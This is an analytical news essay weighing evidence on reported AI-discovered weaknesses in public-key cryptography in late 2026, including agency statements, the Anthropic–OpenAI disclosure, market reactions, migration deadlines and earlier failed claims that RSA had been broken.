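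According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA's guidance suggested that larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap where operators can't upgrade yet. This would be strange advice from an agency that knew a fast way to factor large numbers. If the work of an attack grew as the cube of the key length, moving from 2,048 to 3,072 bits would multiply it by only about 3.4, so a nine-second attack would take about half a minute.

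The advice does not rule out less dramatic progress on factoring, which a longer key might do a great deal to counter. And if the NSA wanted to hide which algorithm had a problem, it would have a reason to leave its existing advice unchanged. The stopgap is evidence against a collapse of RSA, but weaker evidence than it would be if the NSA had no secrets to protect.

The NSA's motives are harder to judge than most because it has two jobs. It protects American networks and gains if operators take the warning seriously and replace old equipment, so it has a reason to make the threat sound large. It also breaks codes and may want to use the same weaknesses against foreign targets, so it has a reason to say as little as possible about them. Neither motive gives it much reason to invent a discovery, particularly one that the companies could have contradicted. Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence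 at NIST, Panic on X* that much of the cryptographic community regards the NSA as a malicious actor, but that the agency had been the most useful source of technical information that week.

Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the government's call the same day. Paoletto (2026) listed them in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* and quoted Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, who called such an NSA warning "quite rare". The companies supported a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which most of them were already working on, so their support doesn't show that they had confirmed the findings.

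On 3 December, NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian understood the research NIST had assessed to be the lattice papers, and pointed out that NIST did not seem to address the private disclosures. He added that NIST had not named an algorithm or made clear whether the hidden problem involves quantum computers. NIST also said it was reassessing its older "quantum-vulnerable" standards. RSA is in that category because of Shor's algorithm, so the label does not indicate whether there is a new attack.

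### Britain confirms a discovery

For one day it was unclear whether the American warning referred to the lattice papers, which had appeared two days before it. Matishak and Martin saw two signs that it didn't. The NSA had written of "companies" in the plural and had not changed its advice on the lattice standards.

On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, told journalists that the discovery concerned "other algorithms" that are in use now and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's paper. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," he said, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

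By calling the discovery "valid", Whitehouse vouched for the mathematics, whereas the American texts state only that companies had disclosed discoveries. But he also said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he did not say whether British mathematicians had checked it themselves. It is therefore unclear whether two governments have examined the work or the British confirmation largely repeats the American one.

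Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or to say whether the threat involves quantum computers. He referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. Whether the threat involves quantum computers matters because the rumor was about ordinary ones. A better quantum attack on RSA would change the timetable, but RSA was already known to be vulnerable to quantum computers.

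He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the threat, which he placed in "the domain of national security", and he said that people generally need not worry about their bank accounts. He may believe that an attack would take resources only a state has, or that criminals don't know the method and won't find it. His reassurance would hold for much longer in the first case, because computing gets cheaper slowly, whereas the method could leak overnight.

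Either way, his remarks are hard to reconcile with the alarming version of the rumor. If two companies had independently found a fast factoring method for ordinary computers within months, an official would be taking a large risk by telling the public that criminals were not a concern. He could be wrong, or relying on secrecy more than he let on, but he had access to classified information and knew that people would hold him to his words.

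Whitehouse spoke of a single discovery, while the NSA wrote of "discoveries" and the companies later wrote of "weaknesses". He may have been speaking loosely, or the NCSC may have received only part of the material. Two companies may also have found the same thing, which he counted once.

The British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the breakthroughs may pose a serious risk to encryption and described the danger as neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). If the paraphrase is accurate, this goes further than the American wording, because it separately denies that the danger is imminent and that it is pervasive. The statement adds political weight, but there is no sign that the office had independent knowledge.

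### What the companies disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement on Saturday, 5 December. It identifies the companies as the source of at least some of the disclosures and connects several events that outsiders had been trying to piece together. On Anthropic's website, the companies made these points:

- Researchers at each company found weaknesses separately, "in recent months", while testing models that neither company had released.
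- The weaknesses are in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they "have always existed".
- They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and have nothing to do with the lattice papers.
- The companies reported them promptly to the US government, which was referring to them in its announcement of 2 December.

"Have always existed" follows from the rest of the sentence, because a fact about numbers was as true in 1977 as it is now, unlike a programming flaw, which begins when somebody writes the faulty line. No software patch can remove a mathematical weakness. If it is serious, users have to choose different parameters or a different algorithm, and anything they encrypted earlier remains exposed to whoever recorded it.

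"Separately" could mean that the two teams found the same weakness or different ones, and neither is reassuring. If both found the same flaw within a few months, a third team with a comparable model could probably find it too. If they found different flaws, there are at least two. The companies seem to have had this in mind when they noted that American labs "are not the only research labs".

The assurance about the post-quantum standards is specific, and an error would hurt both companies because they are moving their own systems to those standards. But it covers only these particular weaknesses. The standards may have others, and the lattice papers had given cryptographers a reason to keep looking.

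### What the companies withheld

The companies did not name an algorithm. They wrote that they were not publishing their methods or "exact discovery timelines", and they gave no figures for the cost of an attack. They also did not say whether an attack would require a quantum computer, whether anyone had tried one on a key of realistic size, or which outside experts had checked the work. Johnson pointed out that neither the companies nor the government had disclosed whether the flaws weaken the assumptions behind the affected standards or break them completely.

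The omission that matters most to an ordinary user is the number of operations the attack takes. "Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics" could accurately describe an attack that takes $2^{100}$ operations to break a given key or one that takes $2^{50}$. A user who knew it was the first could stop worrying for now, even without knowing how the attack worked, while a user who knew it was the second would want to replace the key the same day.

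The discoveries are dated only to "recent months", so it is impossible to tell whether the rumor could have been about them. Word of a discovery made in September could have leaked before the first posts in mid-November, but those posts could not have been about a discovery made in late November.

The companies did not deny the RSA rumor, but one would expect their silence whether or not RSA is involved. If they had said RSA was unaffected, reporters would have asked about other algorithms until the companies refused to discuss one. A company that wants to keep the affected algorithm secret therefore has to stay silent about the unaffected ones too.

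The companies were under suspicion of hiding something dangerous, wanted to avoid a panic, and opposed limits on their research. A finding that sounded important but posed no immediate danger suited them on all three counts. But they are rivals, and each would have had a reason to object if the other had exaggerated. They also chose their words with the government, after what they called "close consultation on what to disclose and when". *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the White House then promoted the statement on X, along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The American agencies and the companies should not count as independent witnesses on how serious the danger is, because they had been talking to each other throughout.

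The table compares what each party asserted and denied. The last column lists possibilities, likely or not, that the wording alone does not rule out.

| Who | Asserted | Denied | Still possible on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | "a significant threat", together with quantum computing | nothing | any level of danger from the discoveries alone |
| NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, 2 December | an impact on some cryptography in use | a threat both "immediate and widespread" | danger to a few targets now, or to many later |
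| Whitehouse of the NCSC, 3 December | a new and valid discovery | any "immediate threat" | danger later, mainly from states |
| British prime minister's office, 3 December | a possible serious risk to encryption | imminent or pervasive danger | limited danger later |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | weaknesses in the mathematics | "an immediate threat to the public" | danger to the public later, or to governments sooner |

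The companies' denial covers only "the public", so it could still be true if there were a weakness that only an intelligence service could exploit, against a handful of foreign ministries. Whitehouse's denial has no such limit, which makes it the firmest official reassurance about the present.

### Unnamed sources on a pause in research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. On 30 November, The Information had reported a pause at OpenAI without attributing it to the agency. Nobody would confirm either report under their own name.

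Two people then told Reuters that Google had also paused. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one of the two people said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The sources also said that the NSA was considering rules under which people in the industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the agency would see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

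People who knew this much about the NSA's proposals probably worked at one of the companies, in government, or close to both. One source said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The other worried that foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Both were arguing against the restrictions, so they may have exaggerated the harm the pause did. They had less to gain from making up the pause itself, which several companies could have denied.

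None of the companies confirmed a pause. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement, in which the companies neither announced a pause nor ruled one out. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. He did not confirm a pause, but his remarks suggest that the government had intervened.

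Some of the reported dates are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's cryptography work had supposedly been on hold since October, but the company gave drafts of the lattice papers to the government on 16 November and published them two weeks later. Google DeepMind's results on 1,024-bit RSA also came out in November. The simplest explanation is that the companies started no new work but kept checking and publishing what they had already finished. The source may also have been describing only one team, not the whole company.

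If the October date is right, the pause is another possible explanation for how the rumor began. Many people notice when a company tells researchers to stop working on a subject, and some of them don't know the reason. An employee could have truthfully told a friend that the government had shut down work on code-breaking, and the friend could have assumed that someone had broken a famous code. Nobody has traced any of the November posts to such a conversation, but it would explain why the people spreading the rumors were sure there was a secret but disagreed about whether it involved elliptic curves, lattices or factoring.

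The pause is weak evidence that a company had found a practical break in RSA. The NSA would also have wanted a pause if a company had found a theoretical weakness in some other system, or if models were improving faster than the agency could follow.

VandeHei's account in Axios supports the last of these. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption, and that private talks had been going on since the summer. He said the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they "plausibly COULD if they threw enough compute at it." He also reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. He did not describe his sources, beyond mentioning a week spent in Washington and San Francisco.

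The meaning of VandeHei's sentence about computing power depends on how much is "enough". Anyone with about a trillion GPU-years of computing power could factor an RSA-2048 key today using the number field sieve. If his sources meant a few months on a large company's own chips, they were describing something close to a practical break. They might also have meant computing power for AI models to look for an attack that nobody has found yet. He also did not name a cipher, so the sentence can't support a conclusion about RSA.

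### "RSA-2048 is not broken"

The Financial Times came closest to answering the rumor when it reported that the companies' findings do not break RSA-2048. Unlike Musk's "few people", its source or sources were commenting on findings that two governments had already confirmed existed, and the claim was specific enough that later events could disprove it.

Anyone in a position to know would have worked for the companies or a government, or been briefed by one of them, and would have had a strong reason to calm banks and investors that week. But a false reassurance would have been reckless, because it would have encouraged people to keep using keys that an attacker could factor. The newspaper's report also agrees with what Whitehouse said on the record about criminals and bank accounts, although he and the newspaper's sources may have relied on the same briefings. The report deserves more weight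 than all the November posts together, but less than a signed statement.

Even if the report is correct, RSA could still have a theoretical weakness. As a hypothetical example, if someone found a factoring method a million times cheaper than the number field sieve, mathematicians would consider it a historic advance and standards bodies would start revising their key-length tables, but factoring a single RSA-2048 key would still cost about $30 billion at September's prices. A reporter could truthfully write that RSA-2048 was not broken whether the companies had found such a method or had found nothing about RSA at all.

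## What markets and deployed systems show

If someone used a practical break of RSA, other people might notice, whatever officials and companies said. By early December, no browser maker, certificate authority or government had publicly reported a forged RSA certificate or software signature that pointed to a new attack. This is reasonable evidence that nobody is using a break on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that nobody has one.

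### Signs of an attack in use

An attack on a certificate authority would be the most likely to attract attention. Anyone who factored an authority's RSA key could sign a certificate for any website. But the major browsers also require proof that a certificate appears in public logs, which anyone can search. The log operators generally sign these proofs with elliptic-curve keys, so factoring alone would not let the forger fake them. The forger would have to submit the certificate to the logs, where the website's owner could find it. Many large companies run software that checks the logs for certificates they did not order.

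An attacker who factored a website's own key would leave much less evidence. The genuine certificate is already in the logs, and the attacker could present it. He would still have to get between a visitor and the site, for instance by controlling a Wi-Fi network, and answer in the site's place. The visitor's browser would show no warning, and an attacker who did this to only a few people might never be caught.

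A malicious software update stays on the victims' machines, so investigators can study it later. The company whose signature it carries can check whether it built the file. If it didn't, investigators would first suspect a stolen signing key, because key theft is far more common than a mathematical breakthrough. The signature would look the same in both cases, so people could mistake evidence that RSA had been broken for evidence of a stolen key.

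Passive decryption leaves no trace, because someone who has recorded traffic can factor the key and decrypt the recording on his own computers. The absence of detected attacks is therefore slightly stronger evidence that nobody is attacking the modern web, where RSA is used only for signatures and an attacker has to interfere with a live connection, than that nobody is decrypting old recordings.

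How much a quiet month means also depends on who the attacker is. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that there is a 1 percent chance that a criminal gang is using a break, and a 90 percent chance that such a gang would be noticed within a month. A quiet month then lowers the estimate to about 0.1 percent. If the suspect is an intelligence service with only a 5 percent chance of being noticed, the estimate falls from 1 percent to 0.95 percent. If a company had found a method and kept it secret and unused, as the rumor claimed, there would be no attacks to notice, so a quiet month would not change the estimate.

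### The fall in bitcoin

Cryptocurrency traders did react. The Rupture Brief put bitcoin near $59,600 at the close on Tuesday, 1 December, and at about $43,300 on Saturday, 5 December, just before OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint statement. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reported that the price had been even lower early that morning, at about half its 4 November level. *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that it was around $46,500 two days after the statement.

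| Date | Bitcoin price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | about $82,000 (implied by "about half") | Inquisitr |
| 1 December, close | $59,600 | The Rupture Brief |
| 5 December, early | below $41,000 | Inquisitr |
| 5 December, just before the statement | $43,300 | The Rupture Brief |
| 5 December, three minutes after it | $44,700 | The Rupture Brief |
| 5 December, mid-afternoon | $43,200 | The Rupture Brief |
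| 7 December | $46,500 | Tangermann |

More than half of the fall between 4 November and the joint statement came before the American warning of 2 December. The rumor started on 15 November, so it may explain some of those early losses, but the dates don't show how much.

Bitcoin prices around the end of November are better evidence, and they suggest that traders largely ignored the rumor about RSA and sold after an official warning that named no algorithm. 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), relaying a report by the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, put bitcoin's loss for the week at about 25 percent after a rebound to $44,600. That implies a price of roughly $59,000 at the start of the week, close to Tuesday's. If so, bitcoin hardly moved on 30 November, the day after Musk's post, when the German agency said it was reviewing the RSA claim. It dropped after the NSA confirmed that AI companies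 had found something.

Borrowed money made the drop steeper. A trader who puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls 10 percent, so the exchange sells the coins before that happens, which pushes the price down further. According to 凤凰网, exchanges closed out more than $4.48 billion of leveraged cryptocurrency positions in 24 hours, including $3.66 billion of bets on rising prices. There was also unrelated bad news. According to a photo caption in The National's *Bitcoin hits 34-month low after AI encryption call* (2026), the slide followed a $6.3 billion breach of Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange.

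Bitcoin's fall would be weak evidence about RSA even if fear of code-breaking had caused all of it, because bitcoin's owners sign their transactions with elliptic-curve keys. On 8 December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reported that Anthropic had identified a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI had largely reproduced the result in November. It added that the finding did not establish a breach of bitcoin or of bank transactions. If the report is right, the sellers had better reason to sell than the November posts gave them, but that reason was unrelated to factoring, the problem on which RSA's security depends.

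According to 凤凰网, two people added to the alarm with their posts that week. One was Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quoted him as writing on 2 December that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". Prince also told organizations to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" could be at risk.

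Prince's post deserves more weight than Musk's because Prince had received a briefing, while Musk had only heard talk. But Prince named both of the main families that post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace, and someone who had promised not to reveal which algorithm had a problem would give the same advice whichever it was. Cloudflare also sells services that help websites switch to post-quantum cryptography.

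The other was Martin Shkreli, an investor, who claimed that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to solve the relevant mathematical problems as efficiently as quantum computers. For factoring, this would mean matching the efficiency of Shor's algorithm without a quantum computer, which is very nearly the polynomial-time version of the RSA rumor. Dan Roberts, a researcher at OpenAI, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, denied it. Their denial is useful evidence because they gave their names and were in a position to know, and because the joint statement had not addressed the point. But it covers only OpenAI and doesn't rule out a factoring method slower than Shor's but still much faster than the number field sieve.

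Bitcoin thefts would be a more useful sign of a cryptographic break than changes in bitcoin's price. Many bitcoin addresses contain only a hash of the owner's public key, and the key itself becomes visible when the owner first spends from the address. Geoffrey Kendrick, who leads digital-asset research at the bank Standard Chartered, estimated that about 2 million bitcoins are in wallets whose owners hold their own keys and whose public keys are already exposed. At $43,300 each, they were worth about $87 billion. Anyone who could compute private keys from public ones could steal these bitcoins, but the thefts would appear on bitcoin's public ledger. 凤凰网 reported no public evidence that AI had broken bitcoin's cryptography.

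RSA has no alarm of this kind. The nearest thing is a challenge number, also called RSA-2048, that the company RSA published along with the ones Lu and Weis factored. But the company withdrew its $200,000 prize in 2007, so a thief has no financial reason to post the factors. On Manifold, people bet play money on the question *Will the prime factors of RSA-2048 be known before 2030?* Before the rumor, about three dozen traders put the chance at 12 percent.

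That 12 percent is a baseline and doesn't measure how anyone reacted to the November posts. It also covers every possible method of factoring the number, including a quantum computer. The bet pays out only if someone produces the factors, so people who bet on "yes" would get nothing if a company could factor the number but kept quiet until 2030.

### Deadlines before and after the rumor

Replacing cryptography takes money and engineers' time, so changes in migration plans can reveal what organizations believe. But before the rumor began, governments had already set most of the deadlines that people quoted in December.

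| Who | What has to happen | Deadline | When set |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | new purchases support quantum-resistant algorithms | 1 January 2027 | before the rumor |
| US national security systems | operators phase out equipment that can't support them | 2030 | before the rumor |
| US federal government | complete the transition | 2030, previously 2035 | earlier in 2026 |
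| Google | switch its own systems | 2029 | by 2 December 2026 |
| British organizations with high-value data | finish the highest-priority work | 1 January 2031 | before the rumor |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | switch their own systems | first half of 2027, previously "several years out" | announced 5 December 2026 |

The NSA (2026) had restated the two national security deadlines on 1 October, six weeks before the first known post. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, explained that an executive order moved the federal deadline and that the NSA's 2 December advisory came 30 days before the purchasing rule takes effect. The agency would have had a reason to remind its suppliers that month even if no AI company had told it anything, but it would not have written the sentence about recent discoveries without the disclosures.

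The British deadline did not change. Around midday on 2 December, Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported that the NCSC wanted organizations to keep to their existing timelines after the lattice papers. In its response to the American advisory, dated the same day, the NCSC called for "urgent action", but still in line with those timelines. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) noted on 3 December that the deadline was the same.

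By then the NCSC had learned of the withheld discovery through classified channels. If it had understood the discovery to be a practical way to factor RSA-2048, it would have been very odd to leave banks and hospitals four years to finish their most urgent work. This is evidence against a practical break, but it isn't conclusive, because agencies take months to change a national timetable and a sudden change would have revealed how serious the discovery was.

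Only the companies' own date for the switch clearly moved after the rumor. Ma reported that Anthropic and OpenAI will finish the switch in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. The companies know what the withheld findings are and are spending their own money, so the decision is good evidence that they take the problem seriously. It doesn't show what the problem is, because the switch replaces both RSA and elliptic curves. The companies may also have been reacting to how quickly their models are improving at mathematics, as well as to what the models had already found.

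Their timetable also leaves some of their systems on older cryptography for up to seven months. This doesn't prove that they feel safe, since no large company can replace all its cryptography in a week. But neither company announced emergency measures, such as taking some services offline, as it probably would have if it expected criminals to be factoring keys by Christmas.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

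There is reason to hurry even without a practical break, because attackers can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it once they are able to. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later" and were worried about it long before AI models did cryptanalysis. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), issued with CISA and NIST, warned that attackers could target sensitive information now and use a future quantum computer to break its encryption. Two months before the rumor, Woollacott's *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (2026) described the same risk as a leading concern for security agencies.

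Suppose a clinic emails a patient's genome to a specialist in December 2026. The clinic's software encrypts the file with a one-time AES key, encrypts that key with the specialist's RSA-2048 public key, and sends both. Someone who controls a router on the route keeps a copy. He can't read it, but storage is cheap. If he can factor the specialist's key in 2038, he can recover the AES key and decrypt the genome without attacking AES. The specialist may have switched to ML-KEM in 2029, but that protects only what people send her afterward. The patient's genome will still be the same in 2038, and each of the patient's children shares half of it.

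The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. Let $x$ be the number of years the information must stay secret, $y$ the number of years until the sender finishes switching, and $z$ the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption. Some secrets will leak if

$$x + y > z.$$

With $x = 50$ and $y = 4$, the clinic would need the old encryption to hold for 54 years. For a card number that expires in three years, it would need to hold for only seven, and a shopper whose browser already uses post-quantum key exchange has even less to worry about. Even an uncertain report of new weaknesses matters to the clinic because it makes a small $z$ more likely, but the shopper can reasonably wait for more information.

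### What is still exposed

The web has done much more to protect messages from later decryption than to protect signatures from forgery. In October 2025, Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic on its network used post-quantum key exchange. Public certificate authorities were not yet issuing post-quantum certificates, so practically every site still proved its identity with an RSA or elliptic-curve signature.

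If somebody factored a site's RSA key, even a browser that used ML-KEM could set up a well-encrypted connection to an impostor's computer. In its October announcement, the NSA called the equivalent danger from quantum computers "trust now, exploit later".

Size is one reason signatures have been slower to move to post-quantum algorithms. An RSA-2048 signature takes 256 bytes, while an ML-DSA signature at the highest security level takes 4,627, about 18 times as many. A laptop can easily handle the larger signatures, but a smart card or an electricity meter might not have enough memory for them, and a browser has to download several signatures each time it connects to a new site.

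Some equipment can't switch at all. Many devices have a public key burned into a chip, which uses it to check the first program that runs when the device starts. The check keeps intruders from installing their own software, but the owner can't replace the key. If it is an RSA key, anyone who factors it can sign software that the device will accept for the rest of its life, and the owner's only complete remedy is to buy new hardware. The NSA singled out these built-in keys and told operators to plan for replacing hardware where necessary. A device bought in 2026 may still be running in 2041, so buyers have to decide now whether to accept a built-in RSA key.

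### What organizations and users should do

The NSA advises organizations to start by listing every place where they use public-key algorithms, including firmware checks, then work out which uses put them at most risk and deal with those first. It also advises them to write post-quantum requirements into new contracts and buy devices with enough spare memory and processing power for later algorithms. Otto added that, under the technical guidance, they should move web services to TLS 1.3.

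Making the list is difficult. A hospital may know which certificate its website uses but not which algorithm its scanners use to check their updates, or whether a supplier's billing program contains an RSA key. The work is useful whichever algorithm turns out to have a problem, so agencies that don't want to name one can still recommend it.

The British advice is similar but calmer. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography. He suggested they adopt the agency's recommended post-quantum settings for TLS and find out what their cloud providers are planning. For most other users and systems, he recommended better general security and a measured approach to the switch. Like CIRG, the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advised organizations to make their algorithms easy to replace.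 Doubts about the long-term strength of lattice standards make this more important, since those standards may also need replacing.

Ordinary users need to do little beyond installing updates for their phones, computers and browsers, which is how most people will get the new algorithms. Changing passwords would not help if RSA were broken, because the new password would travel over the same connections as the old one. Anyone who manages an encrypted email account or a small server should also replace any 1,024-bit RSA keys, which were too weak even before the rumor.

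## Earlier claims and earlier secrets

People have claimed many times that RSA is broken, but no public claim has yet held up against full-size keys with properly random primes. Schneier (2023), in *Breaking RSA with a Quantum Computer*, wrote that cryptographers receive "breakthroughs" from outsiders "several times a year". He gave this as the reason for the RSA Factoring Challenge, a list of numbers that includes RSA-260 and RSA-896. Anyone with a fast factoring method can prove it by posting the two prime factors of one of these numbers.

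If "several" a year means three, people have made about 150 such claims since 1977, all of them wrong. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. By that rule, the next claim has a 1 in 152 chance of being right, or about 0.7 percent. That is probably too low for an expert's claim, since many of the 150 came from amateurs. But professional researchers made all the claims that caused alarm between 2021 and 2024, and those were wrong too.

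### Claims that failed

In March 2021, Claus Schnorr, a retired German mathematician known for a widely used signature scheme, posted a paper on factoring. Its abstract ended with the words "This destroyes the RSA cryptosystem". A July version, *Fast Factoring Integers by SVP Algorithms, corrected* (Schnorr, 2021), estimates that factoring takes 4.2 billion arithmetic operations for a 400-bit number and 84 billion for an 800-bit one. At a billion operations a second, factoring the 800-bit number would take 84 seconds. Factoring RSA-240, which has 795 bits, had taken 900 core-years. If the work kept growing at the rate Schnorr gave, RSA-2048 could be factored in about 80 minutes.

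Such a claim is easy to prove by posting factors, but Schnorr posted none. Wong (2021) logged the reactions in *This destroyes the RSA cryptosystem*. Steve Weis, who would factor RSA-896 five years later, suggested that Schnorr try RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number that nobody factored until September 2026.

Léo Ducas, a lattice specialist in the Netherlands, tested Schnorr's method with a short program, *SchnorrGate*. The method has to collect many relations, each of which is a clue to the factors. In 1,000 attempts at each size, Ducas found 353 relations for 10-bit numbers, 65 for 20-bit numbers, and none for 40-bit or 400-bit numbers. He acknowledged that his program might contain mistakes, but his result agreed with what other experts had calculated. He also pointed out that Schnorr had announced fast factoring at a conference in 2009 and had been working on the idea since 1991.

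The abstract of Schnorr's paper included a sentence claiming to destroy RSA. *No, RSA Is Not Broken* (Schneier, 2021) replied "It does not" on 5 March, days after the paper appeared. Schnorr had dropped the sentence by 12 March, but he put it back in July.

The next scare reused Schnorr's method. In December 2022, 24 Chinese researchers estimated that a quantum computer with 372 qubits could threaten RSA-2048. IBM already had a chip with 433. Gidney's design, in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), needs almost a million qubits, about 2,700 times the Chinese team's estimate. The largest number the Chinese team factored had 48 bits. A laptop can factor a number that size in a fraction of a second by trial division, because there are only about a million primes to try.

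On 3 January 2023, Schneier publicly called this paper "not obviously wrong". By the next day, he had learned that it depended on Schnorr's method and was betting against it. He also quoted Aaronson, who had noticed that the paper's own conclusion called the quantum speedup "unclear". In March 2023, *Pitfalls of the sublinear QAOA-based factorization algorithm* criticized the paper's assumptions in detail.

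The decisive test came in July, when *A comment on "Factoring integers with sublinear resources"* (Khattar and Yosri, 2023) replaced the quantum computer with an exhaustive search on ordinary hardware. Such a search always finds the best answer, so any failure would have to come from the part taken from Schnorr. The method factored numbers of up to 70 bits and failed at 80. Most experts had stopped worrying within two weeks of the original paper's appearance, but it took seven months for somebody to build and test the full method.

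In October 2024, news sites reported that Chinese scientists had cracked "military-grade encryption" with a machine from the Canadian company D-Wave. Schneier (2024) rejected the story on 22 October in *No, the Chinese Have Not Broken Modern Encryption Systems*. The underlying paper had appeared in a Chinese journal in May without causing any alarm. HSToday's *No, Chinese Did Not Crack RSA With Quantum (Yet)* reported that the factored number was 22 bits long.

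Others said the number was 50 bits long, including ch862 (2024) in a question to NIST's public forum, *Are adiabatic quantum computers (like D-Wave) a threat?* The cryptographer Sam Jaques replied the next day. Working from a machine translation, he concluded that the team had used an ordinary computer to shrink the 50-bit problem until very little remained for the quantum machine. D-Wave advertised thousands of qubits, so he wondered why the team had not tried a slightly larger number. "My guess: it doesn't work," he wrote. Xavier Bonnetain could not get the companion paper on secret-key ciphers, but judged from summaries that it provided no information about AES. It was also unclear how the team had gained access to the machine, since D-Wave told The Logic, for *No, Chinese scientists didn't use a quantum computer to break encryption*, that its cloud service was not available in China.

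Jaques noticed that this paper also relied on Schnorr's method. Three of the scares therefore came from one idea that had already failed, so they were not separate signs that RSA was weakening.

A second paper from the Shanghai group seemed to pass the test that the others had failed, but its numbers were unusually easy to factor. In *A First Successful Factorization of RSA-2048 Integer by D-Wave Quantum Computer*, Wang, Yu and Pei (2025) factored ten numbers of 2,048 bits. None of them was the challenge number called RSA-2048, and the abstract acknowledged that they were "special integers". Gutmann and Neuhaus found that the two primes in each number were only 2 or 6 apart, so they can be found close to the number's square root. For example, 3599 is one less than $60^2$, and its factors are 59 and 61. Software that generates real keys keeps the primes far apart. About three months after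 the paper came out, Gutmann and Neuhaus factored all ten numbers with a program for a 1981 home computer, which would take about 16.5 seconds for each. Factoring a full-size number therefore proves little unless somebody else chose the number.

On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* to have found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE, the problem behind ML-KEM. He wrote that it did not break the schemes NIST had chosen. His method required a modulus (the number the arithmetic divides by, keeping only the remainder) of at least about $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of unknowns. In the middle version of ML-KEM, $n$ is 768 and $n^2$ is about 590,000, but the modulus is 3,329.

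Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, called the paper "a serious effort by a serious researcher" and said that the experts he had asked were not ready to give a verdict. Chen said that one early objection turned out not to matter. On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the last of the algorithm's nine steps. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, reproduced the note in which Chen thanked them, said he could not fix the error, and withdrew the claim after eight days. An earlier quantum attack on lattices, by Lior Eldar and Peter Shor in 2016, had lasted about one day.

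No quantum computer could run Chen's algorithm, so he could not demonstrate it on a real key. He included a small two-dimensional simulation with pictures of the first eight steps, but the error was in the ninth.

### Secrets that lasted and a break without warning

The British agency GCHQ had something very like RSA four years before Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published theirs in 1977. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, argued in 1970 that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a way to do it with the product of two large primes. GCHQ kept the work secret until December 1997.

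In the meantime, a rumor about Ellis reached Whitfield Diffie, who had published the idea of public-key cryptography with Martin Hellman in 1976. Diffie visited Ellis in 1982, and Ellis gave him a hint but would not explain it. Diffie had heard a true story from a well-placed source, but he had no evidence to show anyone else.

IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis, a powerful general technique for attacking secret-key ciphers, secret for almost as long. IBM's designers knew about it by 1974 and built DES, the American standard cipher of 1977, to resist it. The NSA also knew the technique and wanted it kept quiet. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the S in RSA, published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, who had been on IBM's team, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known of it earlier.

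In the 1970s, outsiders noticed that nobody would explain certain tables of numbers inside DES, and many suspected that the NSA had used them to plant a weakness. They were right that the tables hid a secret, but it was that the tables made DES stronger. They were also right to complain that its key was too short. Something similar happened in November 2026, when people correctly sensed that the AI companies were hiding cryptographic results and guessed what those results were.

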